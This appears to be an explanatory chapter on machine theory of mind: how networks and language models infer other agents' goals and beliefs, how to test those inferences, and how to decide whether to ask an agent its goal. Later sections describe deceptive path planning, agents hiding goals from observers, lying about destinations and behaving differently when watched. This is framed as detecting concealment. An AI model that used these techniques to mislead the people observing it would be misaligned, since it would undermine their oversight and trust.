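ToMnet's lists of numbers don't separate an agent's desires from its beliefs, so an engineer can't use it to predict what the agent would do if it wanted the same thing but believed something different. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a network that separates them.

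The simulated pedestrians walk around a map with 24 destinations in six categories, such as places to eat and places to attend class. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences (its desires) and a list of the destinations it believes are open. For each trip, it picks a category, then a destination in that category that it believes is open, and walks there by a nearly shortest route. The chosen destination is its intention, or goal. All 24 destinations are actually open, so a false belief is always a belief that a destination is closed.

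The network makes its prediction in three steps:

1. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences from ten of its past trips.
2. It estimates what the pedestrian believes by comparing those trips with five recent ones. If a pedestrian used to visit a café often but has stopped, it may believe that the café is closed.
3. It predicts the goal from these two estimates and the path walked so far.

The third step does not receive the past trips directly, so they can affect the predicted goal only through the estimates of preference and belief. An engineer can edit either estimate and see how the predicted goal changes.

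Doering and colleagues trained the network on 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians, using the simulator's record of each pedestrian's true preferences, beliefs and goals. On new trips by the same pedestrians, it ranked the true goal first 36 per cent of the time after half the path and 56 per cent after the whole path. It was about as accurate at those points for pedestrians it had never seen, at 36 and 57 per cent. With these unfamiliar pedestrians, though, it needed a fifth of the path before it beat a simple rule that ranks destinations by how often the pedestrian has visited them.

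The next table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first in a harder test, where both the pedestrians and their patterns of false belief were new.

| Method | 25% of path | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past visits only | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Network with the current path only | 10% | 28% | 41% | 44% |
| Network with past trips added | 15% | 28% | 38% | 42% |
| The same, also trained on preferences and beliefs | 18% | 29% | 41% | 45% |
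| Structured network | 17% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| Inverse planning | 30% | 40% | 58% | 94% |

The models in the fourth and fifth rows used the same training data and differ only in whether the goal prediction has to pass through the two estimates. At the end of the path, training on preferences and beliefs added about 3 points, and making the prediction pass through the estimates added another 11.

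Inverse planning did best throughout this test, but it had the unusual advantage of assuming that pedestrians take nearly shortest routes, which is how the simulator moves them. It had the same advantage on the trips by familiar pedestrians, but there the structured network did slightly better between 40 and 60 per cent of the path.

The structured network is right only 56 per cent of the time after seeing the whole path, which is odd because the pedestrian has already arrived. Several networks became slightly less accurate between 90 and 100 per cent of the path. Doering and colleagues explain that the networks average over every step and have no signal that the trip has ended. On a path of 20 steps, the destination makes up only a twentieth of that average. An engineer could fix this with a rule that treats the place where an agent stops as its likely goal.

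The structured network was much better at estimating preferences than beliefs. It classified 76 per cent of its belief entries correctly. Always guessing "open" would have been right at least 79 per cent of the time, because the pedestrians believed that at most five of the 24 places were closed. However, the network found some of the false beliefs, which always guessing "open" would never do. Removing the belief estimate changed the accuracy of its goal predictions by less than one point.

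Editing the estimates gave a similar result. When Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's preferences with an idealised preference for one category, the predicted probability of that category rose by about 34 points on average. When they marked the pedestrian's true goal as believed closed, its predicted probability fell by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. In the simulator, a pedestrian never sets out for a place it believes is closed, so the probability should have dropped to zero. The small drop shows that labelling part of a network "belief" doesn't ensure that the rest of the network uses it as one.

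A warehouse robot could learn other machines' preferences from where it has seen them go. Beliefs are harder to learn because there is no simulator to record them. Doering and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence, such as people changing their route only after someone announces a disruption.

### Language models as goal recognisers

A large language model has learnt from text about a huge number of agents, most of them human. An observer could therefore describe an agent's behaviour to the model and ask what the agent's goal is, without any further training.

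Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested this on problems from research on automated planning. Each problem lists the possible actions, the starting situation, the candidate goals and some of the agent's actions, in order but with gaps. In Blocks World, for example, the agent stacks lettered blocks and there are about 20 candidate goals. Other problems involve activities on a campus, drivers delivering packages, and robots moving containers at a dock. The models had to give each goal a probability and return the most probable goal or goals.

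For comparison, Gusmão and colleagues used a recogniser based on landmarks, which are actions that an agent must take to reach a goal whatever plan it follows. The recogniser works out the landmarks for every candidate goal and then calculates

score(goal) = landmarks observed / all landmarks for that goal

In an invented example, the observer has seen three of the four landmarks for a delivery to the loading bay and two of the five for charging. The delivery scores 0.75 and charging 0.40, so the recogniser picks the delivery.

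An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was among those returned, so a recogniser could score well by returning a long list. Precision corrects for this. If a recogniser returns five goals and one is right, the answer counts as accurate but its precision is only 0.2. The table gives averages over all problems in the four domains.

| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions | Precision, 10% | Accuracy, all actions | Precision, all |
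|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 39% | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 28% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 15% | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 16% | 45% | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 3% | 25% | 24% |

With few actions to go on, GPT-OSS looks better than the landmark recogniser, but it returned 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark recogniser. By the end, the two were about equally good. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model when Gusmão and colleagues ran the tests, improved with more evidence but remained well behind. GPT-4o hardly improved. In the dock domain, even after seeing every action, it was no more accurate than picking the same number of goals at random.

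The models also explained their answers. GPT-4o sometimes claimed that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block when several did, or gave one goal the top score when others fitted equally well. GPT-5.4 reasoned better about missing actions, but in one problem it saw every action and still worked out the wrong final stack of blocks. GPT-OSS usually worked out which facts would be true after the observed actions and looked for the goal that matched them best. This method fails when the model mistakes a halfway stage for the finished result. Qwen often returned nothing and once replied only "You put x on table."

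These explanations are limited evidence of how the models reached their answers, because the prompt asked for the probabilities before the explanations. That order may also have hurt GPT-4o, which produced about 900 tokens (pieces of words) per problem. GPT-OSS produced between 7,000 and 11,000, presumably because it worked through the problem before answering. Length alone doesn't help, since Qwen produced even more. Gusmão and colleagues leave for later work whether asking for the reasoning first would improve the results. The prompt also didn't tell the models that actions might be missing, which could explain why some of them treated an incomplete sequence as impossible.

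### Combining language models with inverse planning

A language model can suggest goals that no engineer would have thought to list, but it may weigh the evidence badly. Bayes' rule weighs evidence correctly but needs a list of goals and a probability for each action. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, combined the two in a system called LAIP:

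1. A language model proposes hypotheses about what the agent wants, and can also give them prior probabilities.
2. For each hypothesis, it estimates how likely the agent would be to take each available action.
3. When the agent acts, ordinary code updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

LAIP was tested on a variation of the food-truck study. An agent sees that a Chinese restaurant is open but walks on, past an open Mexican restaurant, until it can see a Japanese one. It then goes back to the Chinese restaurant. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the agent probably likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. LAIP, using GPT-4o, considered 20 hypotheses and gave this ranking a probability of 48 per cent. GPT-4o alone gave it 1 per cent when asked for the probabilities directly, and 12 per cent when asked to reason step by step. If the Japanese restaurant was open, the same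 walk did not suggest a preference for it, and LAIP gave the ranking a probability of 0.3 per cent.

Gelpí and colleagues then tested seven language models on ten such walks and compared their answers with an exact Bayesian calculation. All seven models' answers correlated with the exact ones when the models used LAIP, with a correlation of 0.94 for GPT-4o, but none correlated significantly without it. Smaller models gained most from leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code.

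They also used the goal questions in MMToM-QA, a set of scenarios in which someone searches for objects in a flat. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three types of question and overall.

| | True belief | False belief | Updated belief | All goal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 77% | 65% | 74% |
| GPT-4 alone | 48% | 43% | 3% | 34% |
| LAIP with GPT-4 | 78% | 47% | 80% | 68% |

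LAIP came close to human performance overall. It did better than people on questions where the searcher had updated a belief, but much worse on those where the searcher had a false belief.

In a more open-ended test, a woman called Alice chose food on four occasions. She chose Thai food once, and the other three times illness or a lack of options kept her from having what she liked. LAIP gave a combined probability of 37 per cent to Thai and Indian food, two of her real preferences. The language model alone gave them 5 per cent and mostly inferred that she liked plain or comforting food. LAIP did better because it estimated how likely each choice would have been under each preference. If only one place is open, someone will eat there whatever she prefers, so that choice reveals little about her tastes.

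LAIP leaves it to the engineer to decide what kinds of hypothesis to consider. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automated this step too. Their system starts with as few mental variables as possible, such as a belief or a goal, and has a language model propose values for them and estimate the probabilities. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another variable or an earlier step of the story. It chooses among models of the agent by their utility:

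U = −H − cost, where H is the entropy of the answer and the cost rises with the number of mental variables

In one AutoToM example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging a bouquet with them. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM's first model left out her actions and gave each answer a probability of 50 per cent. The entropy, using natural logarithms, was 0.693 and the complexity penalty was 0.04, so the utility was −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM therefore added her action and her goal to the model. Her use of the roses suggests that she thinks they are fresh.

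On five sets of questions about beliefs, goals and other mental states, AutoToM averaged 81 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-4o, the language model it used. It averaged 83 per cent when people specified the models of the agent by hand, so automating that step reduced accuracy only slightly. AutoToM was also more accurate when it chose which steps of a story to consider than when it considered only the last step or all of them.

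AutoToM's utility rewards certainty even when the answer is wrong. If its first model had given the wrong answer a probability of 99 per cent, the entropy would have been only 0.056 and the utility about −0.10, so AutoToM would have accepted the answer and stopped. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes misses a relevant variable, proposes irrelevant hypotheses, or estimates probabilities badly when several hypotheses are similar.

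Similar hypotheses can distort the result even when the estimates are right. Suppose a language model suggests that a machine may want to recharge, to reach the charger, or to reach the loading bay. The first two describe the same goal. If all three start with equal probability, charging has a probability of 67 per cent before the machine has moved, and it stays there if the machine's movements fit all three equally well. An observer should merge such duplicates before assigning probabilities, and leave some probability for goals that the language model hasn't proposed. Gelpí and colleagues add that a model trained on human writing may propose stereotyped hypotheses.

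### What a right answer shows

In the campus problems, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 100 per cent after seeing a tenth of the actions, but each problem had only two candidate goals and GPT-4o usually returned both. Its precision was 53 per cent, barely better than chance.

Even a single correct answer may have come from a familiar pattern in the training text. Gelpí and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, one by Tomer Ullman and the other by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, in which small changes to theory-of-mind tasks greatly reduced language models' scores. In an invented variation on the story of the hidden treasure, someone moves the treasure while its owner is away, but both hiding places are glass boxes, so she can see where it is when she returns. She should go straight to the new place. A model that has learnt only that people in such stories look in the old place will get this wrong, even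 though it answered the original correctly.

Those studies tested models from 2023 or earlier, and newer models may handle the same alterations better. Gusmão and colleagues point to a similar weakness in planning, where recent models still do much worse when familiar objects and actions have meaningless names. They didn't test this with goal recognition, so GPT-OSS's good results could also have depended on familiar names.

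Another way to check for guesswork, which their tests allow, is to give the observer more evidence and see whether its answers improve. A model that relies on how common each goal is will do as well after seeing one action as after fifty. GPT-4o's accuracy followed that pattern but GPT-OSS's did not, which is better evidence that GPT-OSS used the actions.

Researchers also disagree about what these tests should measure. *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists and engineers differ widely on what counts as theory of mind. It also reports that the psychologist Geoff Bird urged researchers to abandon inadequate tests, and argued that the core of theory of mind is generalising what one learns about a person from one context to another. ToMnet did something like this when it used an agent's behaviour in one maze to predict its behaviour in the next. A question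 about a short story usually gives the model no earlier behaviour to learn from.

### A theory of people, or a simulation of one?

When a language model attributes a goal to someone, it may be applying a learnt theory of people or doing something like simulation. None of these experiments tested which it does, but some of the results are relevant to the question.

ToMnet shows that a network can predict actions based on false beliefs without simulating anyone. It never acted in the maze, so it had no decision process of its own to reuse. A language model could likewise have learnt general rules about people from text. It can predict that a hungry person will look for food, although it has never been hungry. Carauleanu and colleagues' training gives some support to the view that models use such rules, because it made models deceive others much less often but left them able to track other people's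 beliefs. If a model used the same process to deceive others and to track their beliefs, one might expect its answers about beliefs to have changed more.

A language model that acts as an agent uses the same network to choose its own actions and to predict other people's. It is trained largely to continue text that people wrote, so it can produce what someone in a given situation would probably say or do. LAIP relies on this ability when it has the model reason from the observed agent's perspective about what that agent would do. This is closer to Gordon's actor, who becomes the character, than to an observer who asks what they would do themselves.

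If language models simulate, telling them to take the other person's perspective might help. Zhang and colleagues tested SimToM, a prompting method that does this. It raised GPT-4o's score from 50 to 71 per cent on questions about what one person thinks another believes, but lowered it from 64 to 48 per cent on another set of questions about interactions between people. Even a consistent improvement wouldn't have shown that the models simulate, because a reminder to consider what someone knows would also help a model that uses a theory instead.

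A more direct test would be to train a language model to make different choices itself, such as preferring a slow charger to a fast one, and then ask it what other agents would choose. Its predictions should move towards its new preference if it simulates other agents with its own decision process, and stay much the same if it has a separate theory of them. The predictions could also move because the training examples convinced the model that most agents prefer slow chargers. The experimenter could check for this by giving another model the same examples as descriptions of what other agents chose.

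Whether the warehouse robot's language model uses a theory of people or simulates a person, it could describe a slow machine as tired or cautious when the machine actually has a worn wheel. The robot can reduce this risk by giving the model records of what similar machines have done, and by adding mechanical faults to the list of hypotheses before applying Bayes' rule.

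## Checking an attributed goal before acting on it

The robot can be 95 per cent confident that a slow machine is being cautious and still be wrong, because the real cause, such as a worn wheel, may not be on its list of explanations. It should therefore check the goal it has inferred before it tows the machine or clears its way. Predicting new behaviour is usually the easiest check, because the robot only has to keep watching. Changing the machine's surroundings or examining its internals takes more work, and allowing for a machine that can tell it is being watched takes a more complicated model. Asking the machine comes last because it interrupts the machine, but the answer is often worth the interruption.

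### Predicting behaviour in new situations

An observer attributes a goal to an agent because it fits the behaviour the observer has already seen, so that behaviour can't also test the attribution. The observer should work out what the goal predicts in situations it didn't use to infer the goal, do the same for rival explanations, and only then look at what the agent did.

In an invented example, a machine has driven to the far end of the corridor ten times. It may be going to the dock to charge, delivering to the loading bay, or just following a painted line. All three explanations fit the ten trips equally well. The observer then watches the machine in three new situations. For each situation, the table gives the probability of what the machine did under each explanation, as estimated beforehand.

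| What the machine did | Charging | Delivering | Following a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drove to the far end with a full battery | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Drove to the far end when it knew the dock had no power | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Went round a pallet that lay across the line | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Average score | 1.24 | 0.14 | 1.37 |

The score is the negative logarithm of the probability, so lower is better. An observer that gave every outcome a probability of 50 per cent would have scored 0.69. Charging and line-following scored worse, so the observer should reject both. Without this comparison, it might accept the best of several bad explanations.

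If the observer changes an explanation after seeing the results, it needs new situations to test the changed version. The check can't separate explanations that make the same predictions in the tested situations, so the observer should choose situations where their predictions differ. Even then, a reversed goal with a reversed planner will score exactly as well as the original pair, because both pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation.

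### Telling inability from indifference

A machine that never reaches the dock may not have that goal, or it may have the goal but be unable to achieve it. One way to find out is to make the task easier without changing the goal. If the machine drives to the dock as soon as someone clears the aisle, the clutter was probably what stopped it.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied this problem with GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model a map as text, told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, and let it choose one move at a time. The maps were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes.

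On the smallest maps, 97 per cent of the model's moves were on a shortest route, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. The figure was 100 per cent on open floors and 67 per cent in mazes. This suggests that the model was pursuing the goal but some maps were too hard for it. An agent that cared only a little about the goal, and gave up when planning became difficult, might produce the same results.

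Arghal and colleagues also tried maps that hid the squares the agent hadn't yet seen. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps, ran into walls and walked towards known dead ends. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, also retraced its steps and headed for dead ends. The researchers left these maps out of the main study because they couldn't tell whether the models failed because they lacked ability or because they weren't pursuing the goal.

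The experimenters also mirrored, rotated or transposed each map, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changed the difficulty. An agent with a habit of moving right would do much worse on a mirrored map, but these changes made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance.

The model was less consistent when the map contained something that looked like a goal. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the experimenters removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up on 17 per cent of its trips. Of its moves off the shortest route, 75 per cent went towards the key.

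On a third kind of map, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key on 67 per cent of its trips. It reached the goal 71 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent on the same maps without the key.

An observer that saw only these trips might conclude that the model wanted keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learnt from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Their instructions also explained how keys and doors work, which may have drawn its attention to the key. Either way, the observer would have been wrong to bring the model more keys.

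### Looking for the goal inside the agent

An observer with access to an agent's internals can also use a probe. A probe is a small, separate model trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes its input. Arghal and colleagues recorded GPT-OSS-20B's activations just before it started reasoning about a move. They trained a probe to predict from these activations what was on each square of the map: the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Together, these predictions form a decoded map, which the experimenters treat as GPT-OSS-20B's own representation of its surroundings.

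The probe classified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. Its predictions for walls were imprecise, and it often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two steps from the actual goal.

The experimenters then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the decoded one. The experimenters couldn't have learned this from behaviour alone. It suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate internal representation of the map, and that the model was still heading for the goal's location in that representation.

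This evidence is weaker than it looks. In an open area, two of the four possible moves usually lead towards the goal, so a move that is wrong on one map will often be right by chance on a slightly different one. The reverse comparison gave similar figures. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 87 per cent were right on the real one for the smallest maps and 61 per cent for the largest. Overall, the real map explained 87 per cent of the model's moves and the decoded map explained 83 per cent. The decoded map did better when the experimenters allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this may also make it easier for a move to count as right.

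A probe may also decode a goal that has no influence on what the agent does. A delivery machine may store the position of every dock in the building, so a technician who finds one dock's position in its memory can't conclude that the machine is going there. GPT-OSS-20B had the goal square in its instructions, so its activations might have contained the position even if the model hadn't been trying to reach it.

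To find out whether an agent uses the information, an experimenter has to change it and see whether the agent acts differently. Arghal and colleagues moved the goal or the agent on a map, recorded the model's activations, and copied them into a run on the original map. Copying a single layer's activations never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once changed the move, but only at the text describing the map or just before the model's answer. Replacing every layer there is close to showing the model a different map or replacing its answer, so it reveals little about what happens in between. Arghal and colleagues leave open whether the map they decoded causes the model's moves.

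### Movement that makes a goal clear

An agent that knows it is being watched may choose its movements partly for what the observer will infer from them. Movement is *predictable* if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if it helps someone who doesn't know the goal to infer it quickly. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. A straight line is the most predictable movement, but curving away from the other object early on is more legible.

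In an invented example, a machine starts at S on the map below and moves one square at a time. Its goal is the dock, D, and the only other candidate goal is the loading bay, B. Both are seven steps from S.

```
D . . . . . B
. . . . . . .
. . . . . . .
. . . . . . .
. . . S . . .
```

The observer assumes that the machine moves efficiently and starts with equal probabilities for the two goals. A common model of such an observer is

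Pr(g | path so far) ∝ Pr(g) · exp(distance to g at the start − distance to g now)

One step to the left brings the machine closer to the dock and further from the bay, so the probability that the dock is its goal rises to 88 per cent. A step up brings it closer to both and leaves the probability unchanged.

Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, measure the legibility of a whole route by averaging the probability of the true goal over time, with more weight on the early part:

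legibility = Σ (T − t) · Pr(true goal | path up to step t) / Σ (T − t), where T is the length of the route

| Route to the dock | Steps | Legibility |
|---|---|---|
| Three left, then four up | 7 | 0.96 |
| Four up, then three left | 7 | 0.56 |
| Two right, four up, then five left | 11 | 0.12 |

The first route makes the goal clear at no extra cost. Legibility usually has a price, as Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, found when they extended the idea from movement to plans of any kind. Their method has three steps:

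1. A standard planner produces many different plans for the true goal, up to 200 in their tests.
2. For each goal, the method divides the cost of the cheapest plan by the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the actions so far. After two steps to the right on the map above, this ratio is 7/7 for the bay and 7/11 for the dock. A higher ratio makes a goal more probable.
3. The method chooses the plan with the best average legibility, minus a penalty for length.

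They tested this on nine sets of planning problems with simulated observers. In a block-stacking task without the length penalty, the chosen plans were 2.4 times as legible as the most efficient plan but 6.2 times as long. A moderate penalty reduced these figures to 1.2 and 2.5. In a task about attacking computer servers, no plan was more legible than the most efficient one when the observer could see every action.

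The second step has to use the observer's picture of the task, which may differ from the machine's. In Persiani and Hellström's example, a rescue robot searches a building while a commander follows it on a map that shows no obstacles. The robot takes a less efficient route across obstacles because, on the commander's map, that route leads away from the other rooms. Persiani and Hellström call this second-order theory of mind, since the robot is modelling the commander's model of the robot. If the robot is wrong about what the commander can see, a route chosen to make its goal clear may mislead the commander.

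### Movement that hides a goal

An agent can use the same calculation to mislead an observer about its goal. Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, distinguish "showing the false" from "hiding the real". On the small map, going straight up first hides the real goal, because the probabilities of both goals stay at 50 per cent for four steps. Going right first shows a false goal, the bay. After two steps, an observer that assumes efficient movement gives the bay a probability of 98 per cent, and it favours the bay until the machine is four steps from the dock.

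The deception can't last for the whole trip. Masters and Sardina show that every goal is surrounded by an area where this kind of observer will consider it the most probable, whatever route the agent took. On the small map, the machine can't hide its goal once it is less than three steps from the dock, which may be too late for an observer that needs time to prepare.

The detour means something different if the observer also considers that the machine may be hiding its goal. A machine that isn't hiding its goal starts with two steps sideways towards it half the time, and with two steps away from it one time in a hundred. For a machine that is hiding its goal, these probabilities are reversed.

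| Probability beforehand that the machine is hiding its goal | Probability of the bay after two steps right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 12% |

If the machine is as likely to hide its goal as not, the detour isn't evidence either way. If it is more likely to hide its goal, the detour is evidence that the goal is the dock, but the machine could then anticipate this reasoning and go left.

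In *Deceptive Path Planning*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) avoid this endless sequence by looking for a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own. In their game, an attacker travels to one of two goals, and at each step a defender adds a unit of protection to one of them. The defender watches the goal it considers more likely and counts only movement that brings the attacker closer to that goal than it has been before.

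Suppose the defender applies this rule to the dock on the small map. A machine that takes the 11-step detour makes new progress in each of its last seven steps but in none of the first four, so the dock gets seven units of protection, as many as if the machine had taken a direct route. A defender that assumed efficient movement and always protected the more likely goal would have given the dock only four. The rule guarantees this protection only for the goal it is applied to, and a machine heading for the bay could still gain by going straight up first.

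The advantage can be small. In an example on a ten-by-ten map with obstacles, the defender earned an average of 11.4 units against the best attacker using the new rule, and 11 when assuming efficient movement. On maps without obstacles, the two approaches did equally well against that attacker.

Repeated trips also help an observer that learns the true destination afterwards. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* that existing deception methods fail against such an observer, but that their method, which anticipates how the observer will learn, keeps working.

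### The cost of too much suspicion

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated market in which buyers learnt to distort their choices to hide what they liked, and sellers learnt to reinterpret or ignore those choices. An observer that ignores behaviour avoids being deceived by it but also discards honest evidence. In the simulations in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overcautious agents came to believe that an honest partner was tricking them, and did worse as a result.

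Suspicion can also involve projection. In *Trilemma* (2026), language-model agents act for employees, some of whom have secrets. In 62 runs, an agent considered whether a colleague had the same hidden reason as its own employee, such as not wanting to work with a man called Bob. The agents usually reasoned from their own employee's secret, which was weak evidence about anyone else's.

The observer should therefore use evidence to estimate how likely the machine is to be hiding its goal, such as whether it would gain from doing so and whether it takes the same detours when nobody can see it. Adding many more levels of reasoning about what each agent thinks the other is thinking is rarely useful. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) cites earlier findings that agents gain from modelling others, and from modelling what others think of them, but that further levels add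 little.

### Deciding whether to ask

Sometimes watching another agent for longer can't help identify its goal. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) describes a simulated observer that stops watching when the other agent's next movements would be uninformative whichever plausible goal it had. The warehouse robot is in this position when a machine could be heading for either of two neighbouring destinations. If the machine can communicate, the robot can ask which one it is heading for.

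In an invented case, helping is worth 1 if the robot is right about the goal and −3 if it is wrong. Doing nothing is worth 0. Asking costs 0.1 and settles the matter, so the robot can then help correctly. If the robot's probability for its best guess is p, then

- acting at once is worth p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−3) = 4p − 3
- asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

When the robot is 80 per cent confident about the goal, acting at once has an expected value of 0.2, and asking first has an expected value of 0.9. If p is the robot's confidence, acting at once is worth 4p − 3, so it is better than asking only when p is above 97.5 per cent. If a mistake had a value of −30 instead of −3, the robot would need to be about 99.7 per cent sure.

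The machine's answer may be wrong. Suppose the robot gives the dock a probability of 80 per cent and the bay 20 per cent, and the machine names the wrong one at random one time in ten. If it says "dock", the probability of the dock rises to 97 per cent and the robot should help. If it says "bay", the probability of the bay is 69 per cent. Helping would then have a negative expected value, so the robot should hold back. Asking is now worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.56. It is still better than acting at once if more than about 64 per cent of answers are right.

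Unlike random errors, lies favour one answer. Suppose machines heading for the dock always say so, but a share l of those heading for the bay also say "dock", perhaps to make the robot move out of the way. Asking is worth 0.9 − 0.8 · l. If half of the machines heading for the bay lie, it is worth 0.5. If all of them lie, every machine gives the same answer, so the robot learns nothing and has wasted 0.1.

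When a machine has a reason to lie, the robot should ask for something it can check, such as a work order or a battery reading. Movement can also be harder to fake than words, since a false answer takes almost no effort. The false detour on the small map took the machine four extra steps. An honest machine can still be mistaken about what it needs, so the robot should also watch whether its help works.

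### Finding the source of an error

When a check fails, the robot has to work out which of its assumptions was wrong. A missing goal and a wrong planner are easy to confuse, because either can make the robot's predictions poor for every goal on its list. The robot can tell them apart by testing its predictions on trips with known destinations. Those predictions will also be poor if the planner is wrong, but they will be good if the only problem is a missing goal.

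| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's estimate of another machine's need rises and falls with its own charge | Projection of its own state | Read the other machine's gauge, or repeat the estimate as if the robot's own battery were full |
| The robot attributes its own preferences to machines of very different designs | Projection of its own goals | Count its own case as one example, and only for machines that share the relevant parts |
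| The machine refuses help that it seems to need, or works worse after accepting it | Wrong set point | Offer small amounts and note when the machine stops accepting |
| Every goal predicts badly, except on trips with known destinations | Missing candidate | Add goals, mechanical faults and "no goal" to the list, and keep some probability for anything else |
| Predictions are bad even on trips with known destinations, or the mistakes all go in one direction | Wrong planner | Fit the planner to the trips with known destinations, then infer the goal again |
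| The machine fails on hard routes but succeeds on easy ones | Inability that looks like indifference | Remove an obstacle and watch again |
| The machine takes costly detours only when the robot can see it | Concealment | Compare with trips it made unseen, and ask for evidence that the robot can check |
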